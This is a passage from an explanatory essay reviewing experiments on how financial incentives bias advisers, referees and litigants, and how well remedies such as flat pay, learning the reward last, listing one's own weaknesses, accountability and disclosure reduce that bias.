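A referee who keeps both bribes is like someone paid a flat fee, because the verdict doesn't change their income. An insurer could remove one cause of bad advice by paying agents the same for every policy. But Moore's agents leaned towards their own clients even on a flat fee, whereas the referees owed nothing to either competitor. Flat pay may also come too late for people who have already taken a position, since Chen and Gesche's advisers kept recommending the risky investment after the bonus was removed. The bribery experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show whether referees came to believe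 that the better-paid joke was funnier.

The same researchers found a weaker effect of money in a later experiment with a more objective task. In *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes* (2025), referees decided whether a worker had scored enough points in a word game to earn a bonus. Few workers had, but even without bribes or conversation, referees gave the bonus to 21% of those who didn't deserve it. Letting workers chat with the referee raised that share by 16 percentage points. Bribes didn't raise it, although they shifted bonuses towards workers who paid and away from those who had come closest to the target. The risk of an audit cost a referee who took a $3 bribe only 55 cents on average, so a purely selfish referee would have taken it. Removing money from a decision would still leave conversation, which did more to increase undeserved bonuses in this experiment.

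Employers could also reward people for being right. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Larger payments for accuracy helped Zimmermann's participants remember bad results, but making the prize ten times larger did not reduce the debaters' disagreement about facts.

### Learning about the reward last

An insurer that won't give up commissions could hide them until its agents have formed an opinion. In the earlier experiments with lawsuits and paid advisers, people were less biased if they studied the case before they learned which conclusion would benefit them. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, asked whether people would choose this order for themselves to protect against bias.

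In the experiment, advisers recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. The adviser saw one random draw from B as a clue. If the draw paid nothing, the chance that B was the bad version rose to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, and A was the better recommendation. The adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product, often the one the clue counted against.

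The researchers first assigned the order at random. Among advisers with a conflict of interest, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. Showing both on the same screen worked no better than showing the commission first.

Other advisers could choose the order. In a general online sample, 55% asked to see the commission first, as did 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When either choice cost five cents, a third of the commission, 41% paid to see the commission first and 30% paid to see the clue first. Many of those who chose the clue said they wanted to limit their own bias. In a later task, they were also more willing to avoid learning about their commission until they had given their advice.

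The researchers gave advisers their preferred order only three times in four, to separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each one. Advisers who chose to see the commission first and did so gave self-serving advice about 20 percentage points more often than those who chose to see the clue first and did so. Roughly half of this gap came from the order. Seeing the clue first reduced self-serving advice by 9 points among people who wanted that order, and seeing the commission first increased it by about 10 points among people who preferred that. The rest of the gap came from differences between the two groups. When neither group got its preferred order, both gave equally biased advice because the two effects cancelled out.

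Advisers who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to ask to see the commission first, so a voluntary scheme would miss many of the people who need it. A firm would do better to set the order for everyone.

These results also bear on whether people can deceive themselves on purpose. Advisers who deliberately chose to see their commission first gave more biased advice when they got to, even though some philosophers have argued that the intention to deceive oneself would defeat itself. But wanting to see a commission doesn't mean wanting to be fooled, and about a third of these advisers said they were interested in the money.

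The order seems to have changed advisers' advice more than their beliefs. The table converts the researchers' estimates into the probability an adviser would assign to B being the bad version, after a draw that should have raised that probability from 50% to 75%.

| | Chose and got the commission first | Chose and got the clue first |
|---|---|---|
| The clue counted against the commission | 57% | 59% |
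| The clue supported the commission | 59% | 62% |

Everyone reacted too little to the clue, and advisers who saw the commission first reacted less even when the clue suited them. Simple inattention may therefore explain part of the difference. A small change in belief could alter the advice of someone who was almost undecided, but a two-point difference in belief is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap in advice. Some advisers probably knew which product was better and recommended the other.

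In an earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggested telling financial advisers about the commission on a new investment only after they have studied it. They also suggested hiding authors' names from reviewers at first, and irrelevant details about candidates from hiring managers. Withholding information would do little for an insurance agent who has known for ten years which policies pay the highest commissions. A firm could instead give such an agent less room for judgement, as the more structured risk test did for forensic experts.

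### Arguing against oneself

A motorcyclist who sues a driver knows which side he is on from the moment of the crash, so he can't read the evidence before learning his side. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) looked for a remedy that would work even then. They gave 49 pairs of business students the lawsuit from the earlier bargaining experiments, and part of the students' course grades depended on the outcome. Before negotiating, students in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

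| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs in the case | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| How much more the plaintiff expected the judge to award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The students earned money or marks for predicting the judge's award accurately, so the last row is evidence that the exercise changed what they privately believed. People in the second group still disagreed, but the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to expect the larger award.

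Part of the effect may have come from the instructions. Plaintiffs read that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read the opposite, which gave both sides a hint about how to correct their predictions. But writing the list probably mattered, because Babcock and Loewenstein had found in an earlier experiment that informing people of the bias had no effect on their predictions or on how often they settled. People expected the other side to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

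Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, had already found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers did this either by direct instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. One experiment concerned new evidence on social issues, and the other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. If people believe they are already being fair, as Kunda's account suggests, an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

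Listing counterarguments can help experts too. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a suggested value, the value had less influence on their estimates. However, the study tested anchoring, the influence of a number that someone has just mentioned, and not the effect of a financial interest. An agent whose income depends on a policy might list only trivial objections to it.

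### Answering to someone whose view is unknown

People may also consider arguments against their own opinion when they expect to justify it to someone else. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped develop the theory of moral seduction, asked people for their views on subjects such as affirmative action, and told some of them that they would have to defend those views to a listener. Those who knew the listener's politics moved their stated views closer to the listener's. Those who didn't know considered more arguments on both sides, presumably because they couldn't predict the objections.

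In another of Tetlock's experiments, people judged a defendant from written evidence. First impressions normally had too much influence on the verdict. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify themselves removed this excess influence, but telling them afterwards did not. Later work by Tetlock and his colleagues found that people who had already committed to a position mostly used the extra thought to defend it.

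An insurance agent who reports to a sales manager knows the manager's view and is likely to lean towards it. Review by someone whose view the agent doesn't know should work better, provided the agent expects the review before choosing what to recommend. But Tetlock did not pay people for accurate private beliefs, so those who moved towards a listener's politics may have done so only out of politeness.

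### Telling the client about the conflict

Regulators often let advisers keep the reward but require them to disclose it, so that clients can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported that disclosure can make the advice worse. The details here come from Cain's dissertation of the same title, which describes an experiment with 147 students. Some of them guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a value. In two of the three groups, the advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

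| | Adviser gained from an accurate guess | Adviser gained from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gained from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion compared with the adviser's own estimate | Within $1 | $3.32 higher | More than $7 higher |

The advisers were also paid for accurate private estimates, and these did not differ significantly between the groups, although the experiment was small enough to miss a modest difference. Disclosure therefore seems to have increased deliberate exaggeration without changing the advisers' beliefs much. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the guessers earned less, and the advisers more, when the guessers knew about the conflict.

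Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to give their advice less weight, or they may feel that clients who have been warned can look after themselves. The evidence for the second explanation was stronger. People thought misleading someone was less unethical if the conflict had been disclosed. Many advisers exaggerated more when they expected clients to discount their advice, but a smaller group became more cautious.

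Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, an adviser could gain if someone chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose the worse draw, 52% did so when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable refusing it. The pressure eased when the information came secretly from an outside source, when people chose in private, or when they had time to think.

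Later studies found conditions in which disclosure helps. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that it reduced bias when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. In Church and Kuang's study, for example, if the client had asked for sanctions, the system automatically punished any adviser whose advice fell outside the known range. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is good, because a patient can rarely prove that a doctor's advice was wrong, and a doctor may sincerely overrate a drug rather than lie about it.

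The adviser's profession may also matter. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias in advisers who thought they should put clients first and increased it in those who thought self-interest was normal. Cain and Banker argue that even this evidence is more about lying than sincere bias.

Disclosure may help most before anyone gives advice. Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led them to do so. Avoiding the conflict removes the reward for biased advice, so it could prevent sincere bias as well as lies.

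### At work and alone

Disclosure has had the largest tests outside the laboratory, because governments have made it law. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of American laws on payments to doctors. After Massachusetts introduced disclosure, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as brands, which suggests that doctors did more than stop favouring the brands that companies promote. The 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment, but companies began paying larger amounts to fewer doctors. Elsewhere, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. So disclosure may discourage people with little to gain and leave the largest conflicts in place. In India, insurance agents responded to disclosure by switching to policies whose commissions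 they could still keep secret.

| Remedy | Evidence of a change in private belief | Tests outside the laboratory | Can one person use it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that doesn't depend on the verdict | None from the bribery experiments | A market experiment in India | Only by refusing the reward |
| Learning about the reward last | A small shift | Online, including people who said they were professionals | Only if the reward is still unknown |
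| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Yes, with a reward for accuracy | With experts, but only against anchoring | Yes |
| Answering to someone whose view is unknown | Stated views only | None described here | No |
| Disclosure | None from the coin experiment | Laws on payments to doctors and on insurance commissions | Yes, but it can make advice worse |

An insurance agent could judge a new policy before looking up its commission, and write down the best reasons for a client not to buy it. Writing down the reasons works even when the agent already knows the commission. But people who think they are immune to bias are unlikely to start doing either. Babcock and colleagues suggested that courts have litigants list the weaknesses in their own case as part of pretrial conferences, and noted that neither the opponent nor the judge would need to see the list. An insurer could similarly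 add a private page to the form its agents complete before each recommendation.
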